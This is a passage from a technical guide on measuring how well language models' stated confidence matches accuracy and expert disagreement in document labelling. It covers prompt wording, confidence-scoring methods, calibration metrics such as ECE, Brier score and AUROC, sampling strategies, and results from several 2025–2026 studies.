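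If the target is the majority label of a five-person panel, the second paragraph should ask for "the probability that each label is the one most of the five cardiologists chose". If 70% of all cardiologists would record "no" and the rest "yes", a good reply assigns "no" a probability of 70% under the first wording and 84% under the second.

It is uncertain whether models respond to this distinction. Kumaran, Dai and Wang, and Kim and Kang all used questions with an answer key, where the two wordings would mean nearly the same thing. A quick check is to send both versions with the same 50 difficult letters. If the confidence scores are identical, the description of the event probably has no effect on them, and the team can't claim that the model's confidence refers to either target.

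Rewording the confidence question is unlikely to fix severe overconfidence on its own. In one test in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), five models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Asking for a percentage in a differently worded question left every model overconfident and moved four of them by less than 10 points.

The exact wording of the labels also affects confidence. When Kim and Kang replaced one accepted form of a correct trivia answer with the standard form, average confidence rose by 0.114, about twice the difference in confidence between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one (0.056). A team should therefore choose the label strings before the test and not change "no" to "heart failure absent" halfway through.

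The prompt requires a reply in JSON, a standard format that software can read, because some models put the number inside a sentence or leave it out. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* had to exclude prompts for which too few replies contained a readable confidence. Researchers should count and report replies without a readable confidence, since a model may be more likely to break the format on difficult documents.

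### Answers that bunch at the top

Even with a careful prompt, a model will usually give the same few high confidence values over and over. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and a July 2025 version of Grok 4 on 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 radiology reports. Each model answered the questions once with the patient's details and once without, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10 each time. All three favoured a single high score. Claude's was 9, which it gave to 71% of its answers.

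The correlation with accuracy was at most 0.124, but two of the models gave good answers about 94% of the time, which left little variation for any score to explain. Keeping only GPT-4o mini's answers with a confidence of 8 or more would not have helped, because 16.1% of them were inadequate, the same as among all its answers. Most of the serious errors also had high confidence: 106 of 113 for GPT-4o mini, all 7 for Grok, and 16 of 26 for Claude. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers, but it agreed with a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of the 1,200 answers the panel checked.

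Later models also give the same few confidence scores repeatedly. In Dai and Wang's tests, the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's scores on the 0–100 scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2's most common score was 95, and 85% of the answers with that score were right. The scores were still useful. GPT-5.2 had an AUROC of 0.88, which means that, even with few distinct values, its right answers usually had higher scores than its wrong ones.

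When a model's stated confidences bunch at a few values, there are few useful cut-offs for accepting its labels. On a set of film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values and stated exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Merdjanovska and colleagues could reach 97.9% accuracy by rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers. Getting past 98% required the next cut-off up, which rejected 39.7%.

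### Weighting the digits

Their remedy uses probabilities that the model has already calculated. When it writes "95", it has assigned some probability to every other digit that could have stood in each place. Weighting the digits replaces the written number with the average that those probabilities imply:

confidence = Σ 10d · P(tens digit is d) + Σ d · P(units digit is d), with d running from 0 to 9

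Suppose the tens digit had a 70% probability of being 9 and a 30% probability of being 8, and the units digit an 80% probability of being 5 and a 20% probability of being 0. The tens contribute 87 and the units 4, so the written 95 becomes 91. (The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is an approximation.)

On the film reviews, digit weighting turned eight distinct confidence values into 630, and rejecting 28.1% of answers was enough to bring accuracy on the rest above 98%. Averaged over all four tasks, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. Digit weighting is therefore a good way to get finer cut-offs, but it doesn't correct overconfidence. It requires access to token probabilities and a model that writes each digit as a separate token, and a reply of "100" needs special handling.

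### Comparing confidence in rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, do address overconfidence. They start from the observation that a model which knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt puts in front of it. It might give 60% confidence to a claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to a claim that the same actor was born in 1990. Their method, DINCO, uses this inconsistency to work out how far to discount the original number:

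1. The model answers the question and writes several rival answers.
2. It rates each answer in a separate request, without seeing the others.
3. A second, smaller model reduces the weight of rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer.
4. The confidence in the original answer is divided by the weighted total for all the answers, if that total is above 1:

corrected confidence = f(a) ÷ max(1, f(a) + Σ w(r) · f(r))

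Here f(a) is the confidence in the original answer, f(r) is the confidence in a rival answer, and w(r) is that rival answer's weight. The final score is the average of this figure and the share of repeated answers that agree with the original.

For the hospital letter, the rivals are the other labels, so steps 1 and 3 take almost no work. If a model gives 90% to "no" and, in a separate request, 60% to "yes", the total is 1.5 and the corrected confidence in "no" is 60%. If it instead gives 5% to "yes", the total is below 1 and the confidence in "no" stays at 90%.

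DINCO's ECE was lower than the best competing method's by an average of 0.077 and 0.092 on two sets of short factual questions, and by 0.055 on claims in generated biographies. With ten requests per question, it also beat agreement among 100 repeated answers. In some of the experiments, the confidence was the probability of the token "yes" when the model checked an answer, so the gains may differ when the model writes its confidence as a number. The method also assumes that the model inflates its confidence in every competing answer by about the same factor. Kim and Kang found a slight bias of 0.044 towards a model's own wrong answers, which would leave some overconfidence. Trivia and biographies also don't show how DINCO performs when a document really supports two labels, so it needs a separate test against the experts.

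### Token probability and repeated sampling

A team can also estimate confidence from token probabilities or repeated sampling instead of the stated number. Token probabilities add no cost, but the provider has to make them available. Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI and Claude among the services that don't, although Kumaran obtained them for GPT-4o, so access depends on the model. Repeated sampling works with any model. The team asks the same question several times with some randomness switched on, and the confidence is the share of replies that give the same label. Each repetition adds to the cost.

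Merdjanovska and colleagues compared these options on the same four tasks. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Cost | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 | No |
| Two likeliest labels, each with a probability | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 | No |
| Stated number, digits weighted | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 | Yes |
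| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 | No |
| Average stated number over four samples | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 | No |

Stated confidence beat both alternatives here, but other experiments favoured the alternatives. Kumaran found that when models answered without reasoning, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. For reasoning models this advantage disappeared, and stated confidence was better in four of seven comparisons. A likely explanation is that once a model has written several paragraphs ending in "so the answer is no", the next token is almost certain to be "no", however doubtful the reasoning was.

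The comparison between token probability and stated confidence also depends on what text precedes the answer when token probability is measured. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only that text. When the answer followed the bare question, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. When the answer followed the prompt that had produced it, the average for token probability rose to 0.757. The second figure is the appropriate one for the comparison because it uses the prompt the model was given. Token probability also did better than stated confidence in Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues' study of coronary CT reports, one of the few to compare the two on expert-labelled documents.

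Repeated sampling has a similarly mixed record. In tests by Tao, Yeh and colleagues, a version that groups answers by meaning was the best method overall. It did better than stated numbers for the open model GPT-OSS-20B (0.82 against 0.71) but worse for GPT-5 nano (0.67 against 0.84). With a fixed list of labels and only four samples, the score can take very few values, which partly explains its poor results in the table.

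For hospital letters, it makes sense to save the stated confidence and, where available, the token probabilities from every request, and to try repeated sampling on a subset before using it on the rest. The prompt should then stay fixed, because a cut-off chosen under one prompt could be meaningless under another. The average token score for identical answers was 0.149 in one of Kim and Kang's two contexts and 0.732 in the other.

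## Measuring the gap between stated confidence and expert labels

Suppose a team draws 200 hospital letters at random from its archive. For each letter, it has the model's label, the model's stated confidence and the experts' majority label. The team counts the model's label as correct if it matches the majority label, which is a flawed target where experts disagree but keeps the arithmetic simple. The codebook allows three labels, "yes", "no" and "unknown", so a confidence below 50% in the chosen label can make sense. The model's stated confidence is always 95%, 70% or 40%.

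| Stated confidence | Letters | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 150 | 120 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0 points |

A reliability diagram plots the data in this table. Stated confidence is on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers is on the vertical axis, with one point for each group of answers. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration. Points below the line show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. Here, the point for 95% is well below the line, the point for 70% is slightly below, and the point for 40% is exactly on it. A good diagram also shows how many answers each point represents. Without those counts, this one would suggest that the model is best calibrated when it is least sure, even though the point for 40% is based on only ten letters.

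### Expected calibration error

On the diagram, ECE is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_g ÷ n) · |confidence_g − accuracy_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and n is the total. For the 200 letters:

ECE = 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.1225

Without the absolute value, the same sum gives average confidence minus overall accuracy, which shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident overall. In the example, ECE and this signed version are both 0.1225 because no group is underconfident. When some groups are overconfident and others underconfident, their errors offset each other in the signed version but not in ECE. In the age-at-death test by Michael and colleagues, five reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence on average and had a 54.2% chance of being right, a gap of less than one percentage point, but their average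 ECE was 0.037.

Real models usually state more than three values, so researchers sort the answers into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin. Narrow bins may contain only a few answers each, which inflates ECE because a chance deviation in either direction counts as error. A perfectly calibrated model that stated 95%, 70% and 40% on 150, 40 and 10 letters would still have an average ECE of about 0.03.

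Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this kind of inflation in *ProbabilityBench*, using artificial case memos for which they knew the exact probability of each outcome. They scored these true probabilities against sampled outcomes with a stricter measure that also checks calibration within subgroups, and the estimated error was still above zero at every sample size they tried. As with distribution error, a team should calculate this floor for its own sample, here by simulating a perfect model.

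### Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins by scoring each answer separately:

Brier = (1 ÷ n) · Σ (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The 30 wrong answers at 95% therefore contribute 27.1 of the total of 39.0. Dividing the total by 200 gives a Brier score of 0.195.

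If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states confidence p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when p equals q, so both overstating and understating confidence make it worse.

The Brier score also combines calibration with discrimination. If all answers in a group have the same confidence, and a is the overall accuracy, then:

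Brier = a(1 − a) + Σ (n_g ÷ n)(confidence_g − accuracy_g)² − Σ (n_g ÷ n)(accuracy_g − a)²

For the letters, this is 0.1875 + 0.0174 − 0.0100 = 0.1949. The 0.1875 depends only on how often the model is right, the 0.0174 is the penalty for miscalibration, and the 0.0100 is the reduction for sorting the answers into groups with different accuracy. The ten letters at 40% account for 0.0061 of that reduction, more than the other 190 together.

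Because the largest term depends on accuracy, Brier scores are only comparable between models that labelled the same documents.

### AUROC

To calculate AUROC, pair every right answer with every wrong one, and count how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer is higher + ½ · tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 150 × 50 = 7,500 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,556 of them, and 3,988 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (2,556 + 1,994) ÷ 7,500 = 0.61, which is not much better than chance. Over half the pairs are ties because the model's stated confidence is 95% for most of its answers, right or wrong.

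### Always stating 75%

The model is right on 75% of the letters, so if it stated 75% confidence every time, it would have perfect calibration and no discrimination, like Model A in the first section.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 70% or 40% | 0.1225 | 0.195 | 0.61 |
| Always 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| 80%, 65% or 40% | 0 | 0.1775 | 0.61 |

The constant 75% even has a better (lower) Brier score than the original numbers, because the original model's miscalibration raises the score more than its discrimination lowers it. A team should therefore always report AUROC alongside ECE, and compare the Brier score with a(1 − a), the score for always stating the average accuracy a.

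The last row replaces each stated value with the share of answers that were right at that value. This removes the miscalibration and leaves AUROC unchanged, because the order of the answers is the same. (It is also slightly flattering, since it uses the same letters for the correction and the test.)

### Too few low-confidence answers

The sample is large enough to show that the model is overconfident when it states 95% confidence. It got 120 of those 150 answers right, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 73% to 86% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). For answers stated at 70%, the interval is 50% to 78%, so the stated value could be correct. For answers stated at 40%, 4 of 10 were right and the interval is 17% to 69%. The reliability diagram would look the same whether the model was overconfident by 23 points in this group or underconfident by 29.

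The wide interval is a problem because teams most want to understand the low-confidence answers. Narrowing it to about 10 percentage points either side would take roughly 90 answers at 40% confidence. If the model gives that confidence to one letter in 20, a random sample would need about 1,800 letters, each with several expert labels.

A cheaper way is to run the model on the whole archive first, then have the experts label extra letters from the low-confidence group. This measures how often the model is right when it states 40% confidence, but it doesn't show how many letters with a missing page received 95%, which are the more dangerous cases. To find those, the team has to sample ambiguous, incomplete and conflicting documents separately.

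### Sampling difficult documents in extra numbers

The team can sort the archive roughly before anyone labels it, for example by searching for hedging phrases, letters that mention an attachment missing from the file, and patients with letters from more than one clinic. It then draws letters at random from each group. It should not pick letters because the model got them wrong or the experts disagreed, since that would bias the results. The search will miss some difficult letters, which will stay in the group assumed to be clear.

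Suppose the archive behind the 200 letters is 80% clear, and the team draws a second set of 200 with extra difficult letters. The invented results could look like this:

| Kind of letter | Share of archive | Expected in a random 200 | Drawn | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 160 | 80 | 88% | 64 (80%) | 8 points |
| Ambiguous | 8% | 16 | 40 | 80% | 24 (60%) | 20 points |
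| Incomplete | 8% | 16 | 40 | 88% | 20 (50%) | 38 points |
| Conflicting | 4% | 8 | 40 | 85% | 22 (55%) | 30 points |

The model lowers its confidence somewhat on ambiguous letters and not at all on incomplete ones. A random sample could easily miss this pattern. With 8 right answers on 16 incomplete letters, the interval for the true rate would be 28% to 72%. With 20 right answers on 40, it is 35% to 65%, which is still wide but well below the stated 88%.

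The second set as a whole no longer resembles the archive. The model was right on only 65% of it, with an average confidence of 86%, so the overall gap looks like 21 points. To correct this, the team gives each letter a weight:

weight = share of the archive ÷ share of the sample

Clear letters get a weight of 2, ambiguous and incomplete ones 0.4, and conflicting ones 0.2. Weighted accuracy is 75% and weighted confidence is 87%, so the gap is back to 12 points. ECE and the Brier score use sums of weights instead of counts of letters. AUROC weights each pair of letters by the product of their two weights.

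Oversampling difficult letters raises the standard error of the overall accuracy from 3.1 to 3.7 points. This small loss of precision is worth it to report each kind of letter separately.

AUROC should also be reported separately for each kind of letter. If a model states 90% on every clear letter and 60% on every difficult one, its overall AUROC will be above 0.5 because it makes more mistakes on difficult letters. Within each kind, its AUROC will be exactly 0.5, so its stated confidence doesn't help decide which of two difficult letters to check.

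### Nineteen models on social-science labels

In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (September 2026) gave 19 language models 18 labelling tasks with 7,977 items in total. The tasks included recognising emotions, misinformation, politeness and the political leaning of news articles. The models received published prompts with one extra line asking for a confidence from 0 to 100. On three pilot tasks, the extra line changed accuracy by a median of 0.2 percentage points. The main results come from the other 15 tasks. Each item was scored against a single adjudicated label, so the study measures agreement with that label and not with a range of opinion.

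The researchers compared the language models with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that the company TypeSafe released the same month. A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of labels and returns its choice, a probability for every label and a confidence score, but doesn't write text. Jev was less accurate than the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks, but the best model for each task typically cost 44 times as much.

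The researchers preregistered a prediction that Jev would be better calibrated than all 19 language models, but it beat only 16. Its median ECE over the 15 tasks was 0.157. Three Claude models did better by stating their confidence as a number: Opus 5 (0.066), Fable 5.1 (0.073) and Sonnet 5 (0.075). The other language models ranged from 0.167 to 0.333. The 95% intervals for Jev (0.108 to 0.233) and Opus 5 (0.046 to 0.137) overlap, so Opus 5's lead over Jev isn't certain.

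ECE also depends partly on the bins. These figures use 15 bins of equal width. With 15 bins that each hold the same number of answers, Sonnet 5's median ECE doubled to 0.156, about the same as Jev's 0.154, and Fable 5.1's rose to 0.123. Opus 5 was still ahead at 0.089. Ibrahim and Zaki attribute the change to the models' tendency to state a few round numbers. A ranking that depends on the choice of bins is not very reliable, so it makes sense to calculate ECE both ways.

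The models differed most in how often they stated confidence of 90% or more. On the median task, Fable 5.1 did so for 19% of items and was right on 95% of those. GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 86% of items and was right on 64% of those. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative number, apparently to decline the request, on 55% of items. The calibration results exclude those answers, so its median ECE of 0.194 covers less than half of the items.

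The reported "AUC" is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage (the share of answers above a confidence cut-off), so it can't be compared with AUROC. Some of the Brier scores for decision models exceed 1, which is impossible with the formula above, so they can't be compared with the language models' scores. The test sets contain roughly equal numbers of each label, so accuracy at a given confidence could be quite different in an archive where one label is much more common.

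In the empathy task, models had to decide whether a reply in a peer-support conversation showed strong, weak or no "exploration", one element of empathy. The three labels were equally common, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Jev was right on 37% of items. It gave at least 90% confidence on 78% of all items but was right on only 38% of those, so its high confidence was almost no guide to whether it was right. Its ECE was 0.538.

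The language models did no better. Their ECEs on the empathy task ranged from 0.480 to 0.639, and Opus 5, the best calibrated overall, had 0.514. Jev and Gemini 3.8 Flash both chose "none" for the great majority of items. When different systems make the same confident mistake, they may be interpreting the label differently from the annotators. If so, a clearer codebook would help more than a better way of asking for confidence. The failure also has little effect on the summary, since excluding the empathy task would only lower Jev's median ECE from 0.157 to 0.142.

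On a task about features of Indian English, Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.063, among its best, although the researchers had expected its calibration there to be unusually poor. The three Claude models had ECEs between 0.265 and 0.280 on the same task. Good calibration on one labelling task is weak evidence about calibration on another.

Jev's confidence was still useful for deciding which items to pass to a language model. Ibrahim and Zaki used a cascade, which kept Jev's label when its confidence reached a cut-off and passed on the other items. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cut-off of 0.8, the cascade's median accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, at 56% of Gemini's cost. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and a cut-off of 0.5, it was 63.9%, compared with 62.2% for Haiku alone, at 27% of Haiku's cost. A cascade can be more accurate than the stronger system because the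 two systems make different mistakes. It works with imperfect calibration because confident answers only need to be right more often than the rest.

**Individual annotators.** For politeness, the original dataset includes all five annotators' scores, from 1 to 25, for each of 498 requests. The researchers used these scores to check whether stated confidence was lower where the annotators disagreed, and found that it wasn't for any of the six models they tested. The correlation between confidence and the spread of the five scores should have been negative, but it was between 0.03 and 0.14. The only statistically significant values were for Opus 5 (0.14) and Sonnet 5 (0.10), which were slightly *more* confident where people disagreed. The noise in a panel of five could weaken a negative correlation but is unlikely to make it positive. Jev had a respectable ECE of 0.101 on this task, so measuring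 its calibration against the adjudicated label did not reveal the problem.

### Tests with an answer key

Three other studies compared stated confidence with answers that don't depend on expert opinion. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions about physical scenarios, precise arithmetic, exact words in books, and facts unavailable to a model, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers keep the questions private so that models can't be trained on them, and they confirmed each answer by calculation or from primary sources.

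Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini was right more often (83% against 76%), while Opus had the lower ECE (0.069 against 0.086). One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25%. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models mostly stated 25% but were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. This is reassuring for documents with missing information, although it is much more obvious that information is missing when a question comes with no document at all than when a letter is missing a page.

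Michael and colleagues, who also registered their plan in advance, used the answer keys of five existing question sets. For the age-at-death questions, they calculated the true probability of each guess from US government life tables. Apart from one small model, the models were underconfident on science and reading-comprehension questions, where they did well, and overconfident on logic puzzles, where they were right 58.6% of the time. The researchers attribute this pattern to confidence changing less with difficulty than accuracy does.

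On the age-at-death questions, overconfidence rose by an average of 7.3 points in ordinary chat models but only 1.7 points in reasoning models for every 10-point drop in the best achievable score. For Claude Haiku 3, released in 2024, it rose by almost 10 points, so the model's confidence hardly changed as the questions became harder.

The two studies treated unusable replies differently. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted them as random guesses at 25%, so that a model couldn't improve its score by refusing difficult questions. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a readable form, which reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. The excluded puzzles were probably not a random sample. For hospital letters, it is better to count an unusable reply as a guess.

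In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and scored their answers against the exam key. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) and GPT-4o the highest. Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy (90.4%) but fifth in calibration.

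Calibration differed more between specialties than between models. Average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident and least accurate. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance could explain much of the 0.041 but is unlikely to explain the 0.141. The prompt was also a little confusing because it asked the model to rate the "uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where 100 meant "definitely certain".

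| Study | What counted as truth | Models | Range of ECE across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and Zaki | One adjudicated label per item | 19 | 0.066 to 0.333 (median of 15 tasks) |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Verified answers to private questions | 15 | 0.067 to 0.344 |
| Michael and colleagues | Life tables (age-at-death questions only) | 11 | 0.025 to 0.267 |
| Boie and colleagues | Medical exam key | 6 | 0.060 to 0.127 |

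### Are models still overconfident?

Ibrahim and Zaki cite earlier research that found verbalised confidence "systematically overconfident", yet three of the models they tested had median ECEs below 0.08. This is partly because calibration depends on the test as well as the model. A model that states about 95% confidence for every answer looks well calibrated on exam questions that it gets right 91% of the time, as GPT-5 did in the Charité study, but badly overconfident on documents where it is right 60% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an ECE of 0.086 on the private questions and a median of 0.233 on the social-science labels. The settings differed (Ibrahim and Zaki ran it at low reasoning effort), but it was less well calibrated on the labels, as Michael and colleagues' results would predict.

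The Claude models scored better than the others because they used the middle of the confidence scale. On the median task, Sonnet 5 stated 90% confidence or more for fewer than one item in ten. Easy questions can't explain the difference, because all the models labelled the same items, and the Claude models were wrong about 40% of the time on several tasks. "Systematically overconfident" still describes most of the 19 models, but no longer all of them.

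Even the best models did not lower their confidence enough when their accuracy fell sharply, as it did on the Indian English and empathy tasks. A hospital that chose Opus 5 for its low median ECE could not know in advance whether the model would be as poorly calibrated on its incomplete letters as on those tasks, or as well calibrated as on the political leaning of news articles, where its ECE was 0.032. The hospital would have to label enough of the letters to find out.

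## Ambiguous wording: whether low confidence falls where experts disagree

The claim that low confidence is concentrated on ambiguous documents can mean that most low-confidence answers concern ambiguous documents, or that most ambiguous documents get low-confidence answers. Either can easily be true of a model without the other.

### Precision and recall

Suppose a model labels 1,000 hospital letters, 100 of them ambiguous, and a team flags every answer below a chosen confidence.

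| | Low confidence | High confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Clear | 24 | 876 | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Of the 60 low-confidence answers, 36 concern ambiguous letters, so low confidence has a precision of 60% as a sign of ambiguity. This is far better than chance, since 60 letters picked at random would include about six ambiguous ones. But there are 100 ambiguous letters in total, so recall is only 36%, and the other 64 go unflagged. A team that reports only the precision could lead readers to believe that the model finds most of the ambiguity.

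Precision also depends on the share of letters in the archive that are ambiguous, even if the model behaves the same way. If only 20 of the 1,000 letters were ambiguous, the model would flag about 7 of them along with 26 clear ones, and precision would fall to 22%. With 300 ambiguous letters, it would be 85%. Recall is 36% in every case, so it is better for comparing models tested on different archives.

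Recall is also harder to measure. To estimate precision, several experts need to read only the 60 flagged letters. To estimate recall, they also have to find ambiguous letters on which the model was confident, and a random sample of 100 confident answers would include only about seven. This is another reason to oversample difficult letters.

### Split decisions in maths assessment

The most direct test with expert labels comes from school mathematics. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, used Khan Academy conversations in which a chatbot asks a student to explain an answer. For each conversation, a scorer decides whether the student met a criterion, such as understanding why a step is valid. Three experts independently made each of 2,100 such decisions, agreeing unanimously on 1,887 and splitting two to one on 213.

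Three small models scored the same decisions. The prompt contained the problem, the student's answer, the criterion and the conversation. Each model had to write up to 25 words of reasoning, then answer true or false, then give a number from 0 to 100 in reply to "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" Burleigh counted a model's answer as right if it matched the majority label.

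| Model | AUROC | Confidence, unanimous | Confidence, split | Accuracy, unanimous | Accuracy, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 91% | 83% | 95% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 82% | 77% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 99% | 98% | 93% | 61% |

The accuracy columns are approximate. They follow from the overall accuracy and calibration errors that Burleigh reports, assuming the models were overconfident throughout the split decisions.

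All three models' stated confidence was lower where the experts disagreed, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the drop was much too small. Haiku's confidence fell by 8 points while its accuracy fell by about 33. Gemini's confidence fell by little more than one point, and Gemini used only three different confidence values in the whole test.

Confidence was also less informative on split decisions. AUROC fell from 0.876 on unanimous decisions to 0.620 on split ones for Haiku, from 0.778 to 0.595 for GPT-5.4 nano, and from 0.720 to 0.512, which is almost chance, for Gemini. Part of the drop comes from using the majority label as the target. When three experts split two to one, a different panel could easily have produced the opposite majority, and a confidence score can't predict which experts a team recruited.

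Some of the splits may come from careless slips, since the median response took only 4.1 seconds. If each expert mislabelled 3.5% of clear cases, that alone would produce splits on 10% of decisions, the rate Burleigh found. But random slips wouldn't lower the models' confidence, so the gap in confidence suggests many of the splits reflect real difficulty.

Response times support this. Burleigh capped extreme times, adjusted for each expert's usual speed and took the median of the three experts' times. Split decisions took nearly a standard deviation longer than unanimous ones. The models also tended to be less confident on decisions that took the experts longer. The correlation between confidence and time was −0.43 for Haiku, −0.27 for GPT-5.4 nano and −0.18 for Gemini. Burleigh cautions that these correlations don't establish the cause. A long conversation could slow down the experts and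 lower the model's confidence without being ambiguous.

These averages don't give precision or recall, but the study's cascade, which passed low-confidence decisions to a larger model, puts an upper limit on recall. With a confidence cut-off of 77%, Haiku passed 139 decisions to the larger model. Even if all 139 were split decisions, 74 of the 213 splits (35%) would have gone unflagged. The real number is higher if Haiku flagged any unanimous decisions.

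The cascade agreed with the experts almost as closely as Claude Opus 4.6 did alone (a kappa of 0.802 against 0.819), at 76% lower cost and with a 61% shorter median wait. Burleigh could not detect a loss in agreement, but a loss of 0.039 is within the uncertainty. That is larger than the difference between Haiku alone (0.783) and Opus, so the test doesn't show that passing the 139 decisions to Opus helped overall.

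On those 139 decisions, agreement with the experts was poor for Haiku (0.211) and only 0.471 for Opus. A stronger model can resolve cases that were merely too hard for the weaker one, but not cases where the criterion and the conversation support both answers. Many of the remaining disagreements could be of the second kind.

All seven criteria in the study had a kappa of at least 0.70 among the experts. These are good rules with some borderline cases, so the findings about confidence may not apply to a rule that experts interpret in different ways.

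### When models disagree with one another

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used rules of that weaker kind. They took 14 published political science studies, chose one yes/no label from each (whether a speech treats climate change as a security issue, for example), and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models and the three researchers labelled every text with the same codebook. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases, because discussion would have given them guidance the models lacked. Agreement among the researchers ranged from nearly perfect for negative campaigning to slightly below chance for emotive rhetoric in parliament.

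This study measures disagreement between models, not stated confidence. Each model gave only a label, and the researchers calculated how divided the 13 were:

disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

Disagreement among the models is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share that answered "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree, about 0.26 when they vote 11 to 2, and 0.5 when they divide evenly. In the seven studies with the more reliable labels, average disagreement was 0.075 on texts where the three researchers agreed and 0.250 where they split. The averages were similar in the other seven studies, at 0.085 and 0.239.

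An appendix repeats the comparison with five subject specialists. For two of the 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues selected the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists labelled these texts without seeing the models' labels. Pairs of specialists gave the same label 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most and 60% of the time where they agreed least, compared with the 50% expected from tossing coins. The sample is small, and because it consists of extremes, the contrast would be weaker across a whole archive.

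The finding doesn't apply to verbalised confidence. Thirteen models could split seven to six on a text while each states 95% confidence. Disagreement between models may reveal ambiguity because each model settles on one reading and different models settle on different ones. Repeated runs of a single model can also signal ambiguity, but Nakamura and colleagues found them more useful for some models than for others.

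The researchers also tested whether a better codebook would help. The three of them had labelled whether advisers in Cold War crises discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and their agreement was about 0.27 on a scale like kappa's. They then wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When they relabelled the same texts, their agreement rose to 0.64. Several recent models' agreement with the researchers was between 0.54 and 0.64, but two small older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse under the longer instructions.

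The human improvement probably overstates how much the new rules helped, because the people who wrote them had already labelled these texts. The models had no memory of the first round, so their improvement is better evidence that the old codebook was at fault. However, this result covers only one label, and clearer rules don't remove all disagreement. When the researchers used detailed codebooks that other experts had developed for three further datasets, the models still disagreed more on the texts where the researchers disagreed.

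### Evidence against

In Ibrahim and Zaki's politeness test, stated confidence did not drop where people disagreed. The difference from Burleigh's result may come from the task. A maths criterion comes with notes and examples, so a borderline answer visibly lacks something the criterion requires. A request that some people find polite and others find rude may contain no sign that people would disagree about it.

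*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that Tomov and colleagues proved a limit on a large class of uncertainty measures in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025). These measures, which are based on the consistency of repeated answers or on agreement among several models, are guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only when the question is unambiguous. In Tomov and colleagues' experiments on ambiguous questions, they were nearly useless for predicting errors.

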